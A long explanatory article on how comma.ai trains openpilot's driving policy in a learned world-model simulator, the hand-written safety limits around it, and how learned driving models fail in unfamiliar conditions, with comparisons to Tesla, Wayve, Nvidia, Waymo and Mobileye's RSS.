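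$$w: \big((p_1,o_1),\dots,(p_{T-1},o_{T-1}),(p_T,\;\cdot\;)\big) \mapsto p(o_T \mid \dots)$$

The dot marks the missing image. The network learns from moving traffic, so other vehicles don't have to repeat what they did in one particular recording. The network also doesn't need a depth map.

comma's world model is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. In training, software mixes a real image $o$ with random noise $\epsilon$. The network sees the mixture, the earlier images and the poses, and learns to predict $o - \epsilon$, the change that would turn the noise into the image. To generate a new image, the simulator starts from pure noise, adds a fifteenth of the predicted change, asks the network for a new prediction, and repeats this until it has taken 15 steps. All of this happens on compressed versions of the images, which saves a great deal of computing.

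Each generated image becomes part of the input for the next one, so errors also compound in the simulator, and a slightly blurred road leads to a more blurred one. For 30% of the training examples, comma added noise to the past images but labelled them as clean, so that the network would learn to produce a good image from flawed ones. Pomerleau's shifted pictures for ALVINN used much the same idea. Schäfer warned in 2024 that long simulations could still go wrong, because the world model is trained to predict one image at a time and never on whole sequences it has generated.

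### Using the future to show the way back

A world model can simulate the view from the wrong part of the lane, but the policy also has to learn what to do there. It can't reliably learn this from another network trained on human driving, because both networks' data come from drivers who were rarely in the wrong part of the lane.

comma gets around this by letting the network that supplies the answers see the future. The recording continues after the moment at which the simulation starts, so comma gives the world model one second of images and poses from later in the same drive. If $F$ stands for that later second and $H_T$ for everything the world model received before, it now predicts the image from both:

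$$w: (F, H_T) \mapsto p(o_T \mid F, H_T)$$

comma calls this future anchoring. An additional part of the network, the plan head, uses the same input to predict the path that the car will take over the next ten seconds. The network no longer has to decide where a good driver would go, because the later images and poses show where the human went. It has only to find a plausible way of getting there from the car's present position. In comma's experience, a plan head without this information did not steer back from a bad position.

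Future anchoring also affects the simulated images. In examples from *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, the simulated traffic light turns green because the later images show the car moving again. Whatever the policy does, the simulation has to end in something like the scene the human driver reached, so it may not reliably show the consequences of a serious mistake. If the policy brakes too late behind another car, the world model must still connect that moment to later images in which both cars are undamaged. The plan head may correctly indicate harder braking, but the simulated images will probably not show the crash.

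### A car half a metre off its path

Suppose a human drove along the middle of a straight lane at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The simulation begins two seconds into the recording, and the anchor runs from second 8 to second 9. By second 4, the simulated car is half a metre too far right and still pointing straight ahead.

| Component | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| World model | the last two seconds of images and poses, the anchor, and the new pose 0.5 m to the right | an image with the right-hand line closer and the left-hand line further away |
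| Plan head | the same | a path that returns to the middle of the lane by second 8 |
| Vehicle model, in reverse | that path | the target action, a slight curve to the left at constant speed |
| Driving policy | the last two seconds of images, and nothing from the future | its own action, for example straight ahead |
| Training program | both actions | slightly changed values in the policy |

The correction is small. To move half a metre left in four seconds, the car can accelerate to the left at 0.125 metres per second squared for two seconds, then to the right at the same rate for two more. At 20 metres per second, the car starts by following a curve with a radius of 3,200 metres.

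The simulated car then follows the policy's action, not the target. If the policy keeps driving straight, the car is still half a metre off at second 6, with two seconds left before the anchor. The target is then a bend with a radius of 800 metres, four times as sharp as before. The policy therefore practises in the situations that its own mistakes lead to, each with a target that suggests how to recover. Nvidia's software calculated its corrective steering angles with a formula, whereas comma's plan head learned from recordings how drivers get from one position to another.

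Many copies of this simulation run at the same time. Each one uses the latest saved version of the policy and runs until it reaches its anchor, then sends its images, actions and target actions to a central training program. That program trains the policy to give the target actions a higher probability. Because the policy may have changed slightly by the time a simulation finishes, comma calls the method "near on-policy".

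According to *openpilot 0.11*, comma makes the practice harder by adding noise to the steering, the accelerator and brakes, the car's sideways acceleration and its pitch (the angle of its nose). The delay between a command and the car's response also varies. Without these disturbances, the policy would learn to drive one perfectly predictable car, but openpilot has to work in hundreds of car models. In a steering test that comma added in 2026, a Tesla Model Y followed the commanded movement closely, while a Kia EV6 couldn't turn its steering fast enough.

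comma also checked whether the world model moves the view as far as it should. In 1,500 simulations, the researchers pushed the car half a metre to one side over five seconds, and a separate network estimated from the generated images how far it had moved. The view shifted in the right direction, but not by the full half metre. A policy trained on these images could learn to correct a little too strongly, because it sees a smaller error than the one its target action is meant to fix. The 2026 version uses a technique that strengthens the effect of the commanded motion on the image, and comma reports that the generated view now follows commands much more closely.

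### What the tests found

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* compares three policies. One learned off-policy, from recordings alone, one practised in the reprojective simulator, and one practised in the world model. comma tested all three in closed loop in MetaDrive, a conventional driving simulator that uses computer graphics. In 24 scenarios, on straight roads and bends, the car started slightly out of position and had to settle where a human would drive. In 20 others, it had to complete a lane change after a signal to start one.

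The researchers also ran an open-loop test on 1,500 recordings kept out of the training data, measuring the average error in the predicted path.

| | Off-policy | Reprojective simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-centre scenarios passed | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Lane changes completed | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Path error on recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

Of the three policies, the off-policy model predicted human driving most accurately on recordings, but it drove the worst and was the only one that could not reliably stay in its lane. An engineer who looked only at the error on recordings would have chosen it. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in video games, and here it appears in a system that people use on the road.

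The results show that a policy can learn to steer from generated video about as well as from altered real video. This matters because the world model, unlike the reprojective simulator's geometry, can improve with more data. The results don't show that the world model trains better policies than the older simulator, since its policy failed one more lane change and had a larger error on the recordings. The scenarios are few and simple, and they test whether a car returns to its place in the lane, not whether it copes with roadworks or a cyclist.

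comma then put both on-policy models into openpilot and collected about two months of driving from a group of 500 users. With the policy from the reprojective simulator, openpilot was engaged for 27.63% of driving time and 48.10% of the distance, over 47,047 trips. With the policy from the world model, the figures were 29.92% and 52.49%, over 40,026 trips.

These field results cover only steering, because conventional cruise-control code handled the accelerator and brakes using radar and the detected position of the vehicle ahead. The engagement figures measure how much people used the system, not how safely it drove. comma chose them because drivers of a Level 2 system are expected to take over at times, but the paper gives no count of those takeovers or of how many prevented a crash. The percentages imply that cars travelled about two and a half times as fast on average with openpilot engaged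 as without it, so much of the engaged driving was probably on highways, where steering is easiest. Little can be concluded from the figures except that drivers evidently found the system useful enough to leave on for half their miles.

### Learning to choose a speed

Speed control has taken longer. In November 2022 comma introduced Experimental mode, in which the driving model chooses the speed and the driver's cruise setting is only an upper limit. *openpilot 0.9.0* warned users that "frequent mistakes are expected" and recommended the ordinary setting, Chill mode, to anyone who wanted reliability.

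Until 2025, the models also depended on a hand-written program called a model predictive controller. The models predicted the path a human would be driving, which usually began somewhere other than the car's actual position. The controller then calculated a feasible way for the car to reach that path, and engineers had to tune how aggressively it did so. comma later moved the steering part of this program from the car to the training process, where it calculated the target actions. The policies trained this way had no instruction to stay between lane lines, but they learned their corrections from a hand-tuned program.

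*openpilot 0.10*, released in 2025, replaced that program with the plan head for steering in both modes and for speed in Experimental mode. The images still came from the reprojective simulator. Chill mode kept its conventional code for following other vehicles, but comma improved the network that detects them. The software that prepares that network's training data used to discard 78% of the images recorded at low speed. It now discards 52%, and the new network is noticeably better at recognising a stationary car ahead.

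Version 0.11 took the images from a world model as well. kvynlim, in *comma.ai openpilot*, dates the release to 17 March 2026. The world model had grown to 2 billion adjustable values, four times as many as the main one in the 2025 paper. Comma trained it on 2.5 million minutes of video, or nearly five years. It can simulate up to seven seconds at a time, and a single graphics processor generates 12.2 images a second, more than twice real-time speed.

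Earlier models were bad at choosing a speed on an empty highway. A car that started at 55 mph might stay at 55 mph indefinitely. According to *openpilot 0.11*, this happened because the reprojective simulator could show only small changes of speed, so the policy was never trained to correct a wrong speed. In comma's tests on an empty road, the new model chose a speed much more decisively from different starting speeds.

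While investigating the same fault, comma found another cause. A real car's nose dips when it brakes and rises when it accelerates. The simulator changed the car's speed without the matching change in pitch, and the policy could exploit the difference. With realistic pitch, two of six test runs settled at a good speed, compared with none of nine before. The other four still failed, so pitch was not the whole problem.

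comma's usage data show that people on the nightly test version now prefer Experimental mode to the conventional cruise control. Those who install unfinished software are more adventurous than most drivers, however, and a preference is not a safety record. The new speed policy also still has some conventional code behind it, a fallback for the vehicle ahead.

*openpilot 0.11* makes the stronger claim that a policy won't cheat as long as it is smaller than the simulator, arguing that a small network can't learn all the peculiarities of a much larger one. This seems too confident. A policy can cheat using just one peculiarity if it is easy to detect and closely related to the right answer, as the smear was. The size difference may also shrink. The driving model that comma built for its add-on graphics card has a billion adjustable values, half as many as the world model of March 2026.

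### When the recordings are wrong

Even without hand-written driving rules, openpilot's training depends on a lot of other code that can contain mistakes. Programs measure how the recorded car moved, prepare the images and reproduce the car's behaviour in the simulator. The policy can learn an error in any of these programs as if it were good driving. comma attributes most of the improvement in openpilot's driving over the years to finding ordinary bugs, and less to new machine-learning methods.

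In 2017 openpilot steered slightly too far to the right, and for months nobody at comma knew why. The cause was drift in the gyroscope, the sensor that measures rotation. Its readings drifted as the device warmed up, and the phone software corrected them only when the car was stopped. Every device drifted in the same direction, so the recordings all showed the drivers' paths bending slightly the wrong way. More recordings would not have helped, because the errors did not cancel out.

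A different fault appeared in 2019, when cars began to leave clearly marked lanes. In bright sunlight, the software that labelled the training images had misidentified reflections on the bonnet as a lane line, so the network learned to detect a line down the middle of the lane. At the time, openpilot still steered using lane lines.

In October 2020, drivers complained that openpilot was cutting across the inner line on long bends at night. The software that measured the car's motion tracked features in the video, and on dark roads it was tracking the edge of the headlight beam along the painted line. That edge moves with the car, so the software miscalculated the bend and gave the model a path too far to the inside. An oversimplified calculation of how cars turn had a similar effect in the simulator, and comma had to correct that separately.

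Tests on recordings would have been a poor way to catch faults like these. If the same software prepares the training and test data, both contain the same error, and a model that has learned the error will score well. In 2017 comma had no closed-loop simulator tests and relied on one general error figure and what its staff noticed when they drove.

Some faults arise because images are processed differently in training and in the car. Cameras on different devices cover slightly different areas, so software has to fill in the missing edges of some images. comma's training code repeated the outermost pixels, while the code in the car filled the space with zeros, which produced a green border that was absent from the training images. Engineers made four versions of this mistake over the years. Fixing it only required checking that the two pieces of code did the same thing.

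### Is this still imitation?

Behaviour cloning uses only what drivers actually did, but most of the policy's examples in comma's simulator are synthetic. For instance, an example might show the car half a metre to the right of the recorded path and steering back, though no driver did this on that road at that moment. One part of a neural network produces the image and another produces the target action. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* uses the term "imitation learning" only for the off-policy method, which failed most of the tests.

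The method is still closer to imitation than to the main alternative, reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. comma's training doesn't reward avoiding a collision or penalize breaking the speed limit. The targets come from a network that learned only from human driving, and they lead back to a place that a human driver reached. The procedure is very similar to DAgger, except that comma replaces the human expert with a model of human drivers that is given information from a few seconds into the future.

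The replacement avoids DAgger's practical difficulties on real roads but weakens the guarantee. Ross and colleagues assumed that the expert's answers were right, but the plan head only predicts them. Its predictions are most reliable in situations similar to those in the recordings. Drivers wander within their lanes all the time, so the recordings include many deviations of about half a metre. Very few show a driver recovering from a skid or from the wrong side of the road, and the paper doesn't test the plan head in such cases.

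The engineers also decided that good driving, after a mistake, means getting back to where the human was a few seconds later. That is nearly always right on an open road. It's less obviously right if the mistake has changed the situation, for example if the car has drifted so far that another driver has moved over to avoid it. This assumption partly replaces the rule comma removed, which kept the car between two lines, but it is far more flexible and works on roads without lines.

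Schäfer expects comma to need reinforcement learning eventually. Comma could use it to reward the world model for realistic sequences and to train the low-level controllers that carry out the policy's actions. Later, the device itself could learn from the moments when its driver takes over. Takeovers would show which of the system's own actions a human found unacceptable, which recordings of good driving can't show. The two-step training in *openpilot 0.11* does not use takeovers.

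## Which parts of these systems are still written by hand?

openpilot's learned policy does not control the car alone. Conventional code decides whether its commands reach the car and how strong they can be. On many cars other code sets the speed, and openpilot also has rules for what to do when the driver looks away for too long. Apart from the code that follows the vehicle ahead, hardly any of these hand-written parts deal with the road. They deal with the driver and the car's controls.

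### Cruise control and the vehicle ahead

On cars where openpilot only steers, the manufacturer's cruise control still keeps the distance to the vehicle ahead. That code can prevent a collision when the vehicle slows down, even if the learned policy is steering badly. But the policy can't make the cruise control slow the car, so it may hold 60 mph into a bend that openpilot can't steer around.

Where openpilot sets the speed itself, Chill mode still relies on hand-written code. An older version of comma's speed planner, *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner*, limits acceleration to 1.6 metres per second squared from a standstill and to 0.8 at 25 metres per second (56 mph). A second rule lowers the limit in bends. If $a_y$ is the car's sideways acceleration and $a_{\text{total}}$ the most it may have in all directions together, the car may speed up by at most

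$$a_x = \sqrt{a_{\text{total}}^2 - a_y^2}$$

At 20 metres per second the total is 1.7, so a bend that uses up 1.5 leaves 0.8. According to a comment in the code, the rule exists because the system can lose track of the vehicle ahead in a bend and start accelerating towards the set speed. The rule makes that acceleration gentler but doesn't help the system detect the vehicle again. Another comment warns that the formula for $a_y$ "is incorrect". That comment made the mistake easy to find, but the code stayed in the planner.

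The hand-written fallback for the vehicle ahead stays active in Experimental mode. It can stop the learned policy from getting too close to a car that openpilot has detected, but not to one it has missed. The detections come from the same network that supplies the policy with image features, as *openpilot 0.11* explains. If low sun hides a parked lorry from the policy, the fallback will probably miss the lorry too.

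Radar is of limited help in detecting stopped vehicles. A stopped car and a manhole cover can look the same to it, so the software needs the camera to confirm that there is something to brake for. comma warns on its *Limitations* page that the cruise control may not work properly when there is a stationary vehicle in the lane, or when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals one. For version 0.10, comma tested its improved detector in 25 simulated approaches to a stopped car. NHTSA is investigating five crashes into stopped or slow-moving vehicles, at least one apparently involving a modified version of openpilot, according to Lambert's *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026).

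### What happens at a red light

comma's documents seem to disagree about traffic lights. The *Limitations* page states that traffic signs and stop lights "are not detected by openpilot at this time", and that openpilot doesn't detect speed limits either. But *openpilot 0.9.0* lists stopping at red lights and stop signs among the things that Experimental mode does.

openpilot has no separate traffic-light detector and no rule that red means stop. Its policy has learned from recordings that people stop at red lights, without being given a definition of a traffic light. comma calls this "the magic of end-to-end", but it also means that no part of the program guarantees a stop.

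| Car and setting | What controls the speed | At a red light with no car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Factory cruise control | the manufacturer's code | the driver must brake |
| openpilot, Chill mode | comma's hand-written code | openpilot may stop accelerating, but the driver must brake |
| openpilot, Experimental mode | the learned policy | openpilot tries to stop, and the driver must brake if it doesn't |

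The middle row describes a compromise that comma added later. In Chill mode, the driving model predicts when a human would press the pedals, and the hand-written code uses this prediction to avoid accelerating towards a light. The car coasts until the driver takes over. The same applies to stop signs, which openpilot handles only in Experimental mode.

### Limits on steering and braking

Every command passes through the panda, a small separate processor between openpilot's main computer and the car. Its program enforces two requirements from comma's *Safety* page. The driver must be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react.

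The first requirement depends on a single on-off value called `controls_allowed`. Turning on cruise control switches it on, and braking or cancelling switches it off. The panda then blocks openpilot's control messages. According to the documentation for *opendbc*, the software library that contains this code, the panda starts in a silent mode in which it sends nothing to the car.

For the second requirement, the panda limits steering so that even the strongest permitted command takes 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.6-metre lane, has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so if the policy suddenly steered as hard as the panda allows, the wheels would reach the line in a little under 0.9 seconds. An attentive driver with hands on the wheel has a fair chance of reacting in time, but one reading a text message doesn't.

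The exact limits depend on the car. When comma added support for Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y in 2025, it redesigned the limits for cars that accept a steering angle so that the maximum sideways acceleration and how quickly it can change are the same at all speeds (*openpilot 0.9.9*).

These limits also apply when a strong response would be right. In 2018 comma set maximum braking at 3.5 metres per second squared, to protect people from violent braking for no reason. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) needs 129 metres to stop at that rate. At 8 metres per second squared, roughly the most that good tyres manage on a dry road, it needs 56 metres. The limits don't help if the policy fails to react to a parked car, because the panda checks how strong a command is and has no information about what is on the road.

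comma's blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* nevertheless maintains that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network". This is correct if functional safety means that a fault can't make the car do something violent or keep the driver from taking over. The post also argues that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option", which is only true if the driver is ready to act. Doing nothing 100 metres behind a stationary lorry leads to a crash. So does steering gently towards a barrier for three seconds, and every command on the way there would be within the limits.

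Most of the panda's rules compare a number with a threshold, so it's enough to test values just below and just above it. Nobody can test a driving policy this way, because it's a neural network with millions of adjustable values and no thresholds to test around. comma requires its tests to run every line of the code for the panda's rules. Another program deliberately puts errors into that code to see whether the tests catch them, which used to take 45 minutes and now takes 30 seconds.

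People can also remove the limits, because openpilot is free software. comma tells those who publish modified versions to keep the safety tests and driver monitoring intact, and bans them and their users from its servers if they don't. It cannot stop anyone from installing such a version.

### Watching the driver

Because openpilot relies heavily on the driver, it uses the cabin camera to check whether the driver is watching the road. According to CleanTechnica's *Comma.ai Adds Driver Monitoring To Its Self-Driving Software Stack* (2018), the first version showed a warning on the screen after the driver had looked away for more than two seconds, and began to slow the car gently after six seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 180 metres in six seconds.

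In this layer, a neural network estimates from the image whether the driver is distracted, and hand-written code decides when to warn and when to slow down. To avoid labeling huge numbers of cabin images by hand, comma trained the network for version 0.9.0 partly on the car's logs, to predict whether the driver was about to touch the controls. The new model caught 15% more distractions without extra false alarms. After comma later improved phone detection, drivers in a sample of 71 devices spent less time on their phones with openpilot engaged.

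Driver monitoring can prevent long periods of obvious inattention, but it can't measure whether a driver facing the road is thinking about it. According to the *Limitations* page, the system also can't always detect tiredness and may fail in the dark, in bright light or when part of the driver's face is out of view.

comma expected this problem to get worse as the driving got better. In *Safety and Driver Attention*, it argued that nobody would mistake openpilot for a superhuman driver while it made frequent mistakes, but that people might once there were hours between them. A better policy could then leave the driver less prepared for the mistakes that remain.

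### Tesla, Wayve and Nvidia

Tesla went furthest in replacing hand-written driving code in a system already on sale. Before version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which reached customers in early 2024, neural networks identified the lanes, vehicles and signals, and a largely hand-written program decided what the car should do. The version 12 release notes describe a single end-to-end network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, which replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code. Highway driving used the older software until later versions.

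Elon Musk demonstrated the new version in a live broadcast in August 2023 and said that no line of its code defined a stop sign or a roundabout. During the drive, the car started forward at a red light, apparently because the arrow for the left-turn lane had turned green, and Musk had to brake. He said the fix was to train the network on more video of such lights. With a hand-coded planner, an engineer could at least have checked whether the program had picked the wrong light or failed to respond to the right one.

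Wayve, a London company that supplies driving software to carmakers, never built a large coded planner. It trains one model to turn sensor data into driving, and argues that systems built on hand-written rules and detailed maps need too much new engineering for each city. Wayve reported in 2025 that, after training on about 500 hours of American driving data, its British-trained model drove as well in the United States as in Britain. This supports Wayve's argument about expanding to new places, but Wayve ran the test itself, and a model can perform equally well in two countries without being safe in either. Nissan plans to use Wayve's software with lidar in its driver-assistance system from the 2027 financial year.

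Nvidia, an early advocate of end-to-end driving, has since built two systems that run side by side in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end model does most of the driving, and a conventional modular system serves as a safeguard. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in January 2026 that another program checks whether the end-to-end model can handle the situation with confidence, and switches to the conventional system if it can't. The driver must still supervise the car.

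This arrangement works only as well as the program that chooses between the two systems. If the end-to-end model is wrong with high confidence, that program may never select the conventional system. The CLA also has ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors, so its second system has much more sensor data than a windscreen device would.

### What a rule can guarantee

People who want to keep hand-written rules mainly argue that engineers can inspect them, that they limit how bad the worst case can be, and that they can express the law. Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance cameras and chips, tried to achieve all three in 2017 with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS calculates, in metres, the safe distance that traffic law requires drivers to keep but doesn't specify.

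Suppose a car is travelling at speed $v_r$ behind another at speed $v_f$. The front car brakes as hard as it can, at rate $b_{\max}$. The rear car takes $\rho$ seconds to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating at rate $a$ during that time. It then brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$. The minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

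or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are how far the rear car travels before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

In one example, two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, the response time is one second, and the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car follows comma's 2018 limits of 2 metres per second squared for acceleration and 3.5 for braking. It travels 26 metres while accelerating during the response time and another 104 while braking. The front car needs 39 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 91 metres.

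Anyone can check this calculation, and if its assumptions hold, the rear car won't hit the front one. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) states the guarantee more generally, saying that there will be no collisions if every vehicle keeps a safe distance. No neural network for driving has a comparable proof of safety.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, though. The familiar two-second rule gives only 50 metres at this speed, and in heavy traffic other drivers would keep moving into a 91-metre gap. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 3.5, the answer drops to 48 metres. Somebody has to choose that braking rate, because the formula doesn't determine it. RSS also assumes that other drivers behave responsibly. According to the same paper, methods that treat them as adversaries often make a car too cautious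 to make progress. The paper also shows that a car can safely follow more closely if it is allowed to swerve as well as brake.

Engineers can write rules that break the law as well as rules that follow it. An earlier version of Tesla's software had a coded feature that let the car roll slowly through some stop signs under conditions such as low speed and no pedestrians nearby. After NHTSA objected, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in early 2022 and switched the feature off with a software update. Because the feature was a separate piece of code, the agency could discuss its exact conditions and Tesla could remove it. A network trained on ordinary drivers, who often roll through stop signs, may learn a similar habit that can't be removed by switching off a single feature.

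### Where rules run out

The most serious objection is that a rule can act only on what the system has perceived. If the vehicle ahead is stationary, the last term of the RSS formula becomes zero and the safe distance in the example rises to 130 metres. A detector that first recognises a parked lorry at 80 metres will trigger the rule 50 metres too late, even though the formula is correct.

Hand-written rules can still be useful. A policy can fail because it didn't detect the lorry, or because it detected the lorry but made a bad decision, as the simulated cars did when they learned to stay stopped. A rule that uses the same cameras can correct a bad decision but can't catch a missed object. Catching missed objects requires sensors or software that fail in different circumstances, so Mobileye builds two separate perception systems for its driverless vehicles, one that uses only cameras and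 one that uses radar and lidar. Consumer hardware is cheap largely because it leaves out expensive additions like these.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, made another argument in October 2025, using the example of a large puddle covering the car's lane. Driving through it is unpleasant and possibly dangerous, but going around it means entering the oncoming lane, which most people do if the road ahead is clear. A rule against entering the oncoming lane would wrongly forbid this, and an exception for puddles would need further exceptions for bends, hills and approaching cars. Elluswamy also pointed out that information is lost between perception and planning, because a list of detected objects may leave out what matters about them.

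The puddle is a good argument against using rules for all of a car's driving, but a weaker one against a few simple rules that only prevent collisions, because the network can still choose between the puddle and the empty lane. Nvidia's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* proposes a layer of such rules. It can be added to any driving software, rests on one core principle instead of a long list of exceptions, and keeps obstacle avoidance separate from the complicated rules of the road. Nvidia says it has proved the layer's guarantees mathematically. Like the guarantees of RSS, they apply to the obstacles the system has detected, and a false detection could make such a layer brake hard in front of following traffic.

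The claim that rules don't scale has better support. Tesla removed 300,000 lines of them, and comma's cars steered better on unmarked roads once the software no longer depended on lane lines. But those rules governed how the car drove. Extending the panda's limits to every model that openpilot supports has been comparatively easy, because each new car needs its own thresholds and tests but not a new approach to driving.

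Waymo, which has the most experience carrying passengers without a driver, uses large learned models but still checks their output. Its researchers gave one reason in 2024, when they described EMMA, an experimental model that plans a path from camera images. Because EMMA doesn't need to identify objects or lanes before planning, its plan is hard to verify, either during the drive or afterwards. It can also list the objects when asked, but nothing guarantees that the list agrees with the plan. In December 2025 Waymo said the system in its cars keeps an explicit record of objects and road layout alongside its learned features, and that a separate onboard layer checks each planned path. The company said this also makes training and simulation more efficient.

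Waymo's choice is evidence that a combined design can work without a driver. It doesn't prove that the checks make it work, because Waymo's cars also use lidar and detailed maps and operate in a limited area.

A comma four has no second set of outward-facing sensors for this kind of check. The closest thing on most cars is the factory's automatic emergency braking, which has its own camera or radar and can usually brake harder than openpilot is allowed to. According to *Integration with Stock Features*, a page of comma's documentation, openpilot should leave the factory system working. *Roadmap* lists comma's own emergency braking as a goal for openpilot 1.0. On some Hyundai models, however, openpilot could control speed only by disabling the car's radar and factory safety features. In 2021 comma decided to leave speed control to the factory cruise control on those cars until its own software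 could do well without radar.

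## How do learned driving models fail in conditions they have rarely seen?

A car can end up in an unfamiliar situation even if its driving model has made no mistake. Compounding error starts with the model's own steering, but a car centered in its lane can still encounter snow, a fallen ladder or a van swerving across two lanes.

On public roads, it is hard to tell whether an unfamiliar element caused a failure or the model would have failed anyway. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) addresses this with pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. One route in each pair resembles the training data, and the other changes something, such as how things look, how the road is laid out or how other road users behave. The difference in results measures the effect of that change. The test has 200 routes and 17 new kinds of scenario. Some failures among the seven models tested were very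 basic, such as ignoring objects clearly visible in the lidar data, which better sensors alone would not have helped.

### Why an unfamiliar image still produces a confident path

A neural network returns an output for any image of the right size, even one that doesn't show a road. When an image is very different from the recorded examples, the output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, which the training error does not measure.

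Many driving networks output a single steering angle. *CARIL* (Delavari, Khalil and Kwon, 2025) points out that these networks give precise commands but no measure of how reliable each one is. A command to steer 2 degrees left looks the same whether the training data included ten thousand similar images or none.

Networks that output probabilities have a related problem. Suppose a network chooses between left, straight on and right by computing a score $z_i$ for each and converting the scores into probabilities:

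$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a snow-covered junction produces the scores 6, 1 and 1, a network choosing among three options gives the first a probability of 98.7%. This high probability means only that the first score is well above the others. The three probabilities must add up to 1, and there is no fourth option for a scene unlike the training data.

### Night, snow and a new city

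Some driving conditions appear much less often in recordings than others. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses 8,192 hours of driving that researchers at Nvidia assembled from more than ten countries. About 9% of it took place at night and 5% on snow or ice. If darkness and snow or ice occur independently, about 37 of those hours show driving on snow or ice at night.

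In 2022, Chen and colleagues ran staged tests of openpilot in Shanghai with the comma two, an earlier device that steered by a single forward camera. The failures they documented included one at night, when openpilot did not detect the vehicles ahead. Its distance estimates for a stationary car were good up to about 50 metres, but averaged 64 metres when the car was 80 metres away. When the car ahead was driving at 60 km/h, the speed estimates averaged 46 km/h and varied widely. These errors are on the cautious side, since they make the other car seem closer and slower than it is. comma has since replaced both the cameras and the model, so the figures don't describe the current system, but they show that the earlier one's estimates got worse even in ordinary traffic.

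When a driving model is used in a new city, the buildings, signs and road markings all change at once. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) measures the effect on SparseDrive, a research model that plans a path from camera images. The researchers trained it only on the Boston part of nuScenes, a public dataset, and tested it on recordings from three districts of Singapore, where people drive on the left. They also tried test-time adaptation, in which the model keeps adjusting itself to new images as it runs.

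| Test area | Path error (m) | Path error with adaptation (m) | Collisions (%) | Collisions with adaptation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 | – | 0.01 | – |
| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| One-North | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Holland Village | 1.32 | 1.25 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Path error roughly doubled from Boston to Singapore, while the collision rate rose by a factor of 10 to 51. In this open-loop test, a collision means that the planned path ran into a recorded road user, who could not react. Left-hand traffic can't be the whole explanation, because collisions were about five times as common in Holland Village as in Queenstown, and both districts drive on the left. Adaptation helped everywhere, but the results remained far worse than in Boston.

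These results may be consistent with Wayve's report that its British-trained model drove equally well in the United States after some local training. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) argues that large models can transfer to cities similar enough to those in their training data, but still need local recordings for cities with clearly different traffic patterns.

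Average scores can hide a model's weakness in rare conditions. AD-MLP, a very simple model, plans from the car's own motion, with no view of the road. *RoCA* (2025) reports that its planned paths led to collisions in 0.28% of cases on the full nuScenes test set, fewer than for some camera-based models, but in 1.40% on a smaller, targeted set. *Driving on Memory* (2026) notes that AD-MLP fails on a closed-loop benchmark with a smaller share of straight driving.

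### Roundabouts, hills and traffic cones

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas et al., 2020) tested driving models on road features missing from their training data. The models learned from demonstrations by CARLA's autopilot in one simulated town that had no roundabouts, hills or junctions at odd angles. They then drove through all three, ten times for each pair of start and destination points. A run succeeded if the car arrived without a crash or traffic violation.

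| Model | Odd-angled turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Imitation Learning | 66% | 60% | 20% |
| Learning by Cheating, from camera images | 0% | 50% | 8% |
| Learning by Cheating, from exact simulator data | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Deep Imitative Model | 74% | 70% | 20% |

Learning by Cheating and the Deep Imitative Model had both scored almost 100% in an earlier CARLA test set in a town that was new to them but made of familiar parts.

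The version of Learning by Cheating in the third row read the state of the road and traffic directly from the simulator, so it had nothing to misperceive, but it still failed nearly every run. It had not learned what to do at a roundabout, which a better camera would not have fixed.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, does not remove the problem either. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares three policies trained this way in one CARLA town. In four other towns, their average success rates were 5.8%, 6.8% and 14.3%. But the policy with the lowest success rate also had the lowest average collision speed, about 5 km/h compared with 11.

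Unlike rare layouts, rare objects may not be detected by a model at all. In Shanghai, openpilot did not identify traffic cones, pedestrians or bicycles in the road. Rarity may not have been the main cause, because Chen and colleagues list no output for cones or pedestrians in openpilot's network. If the network has no output for an object and hand-written code controls the speed, training on more video of that object will not make the car brake for it.

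### When other drivers do something unusual

openpilot coped with cars that moved into its lane on straight roads at 30 to 90 km/h. But when another car cut in very close, openpilot could react too slowly even at low speed. It also lost track of a leading car that turned quickly out of view.

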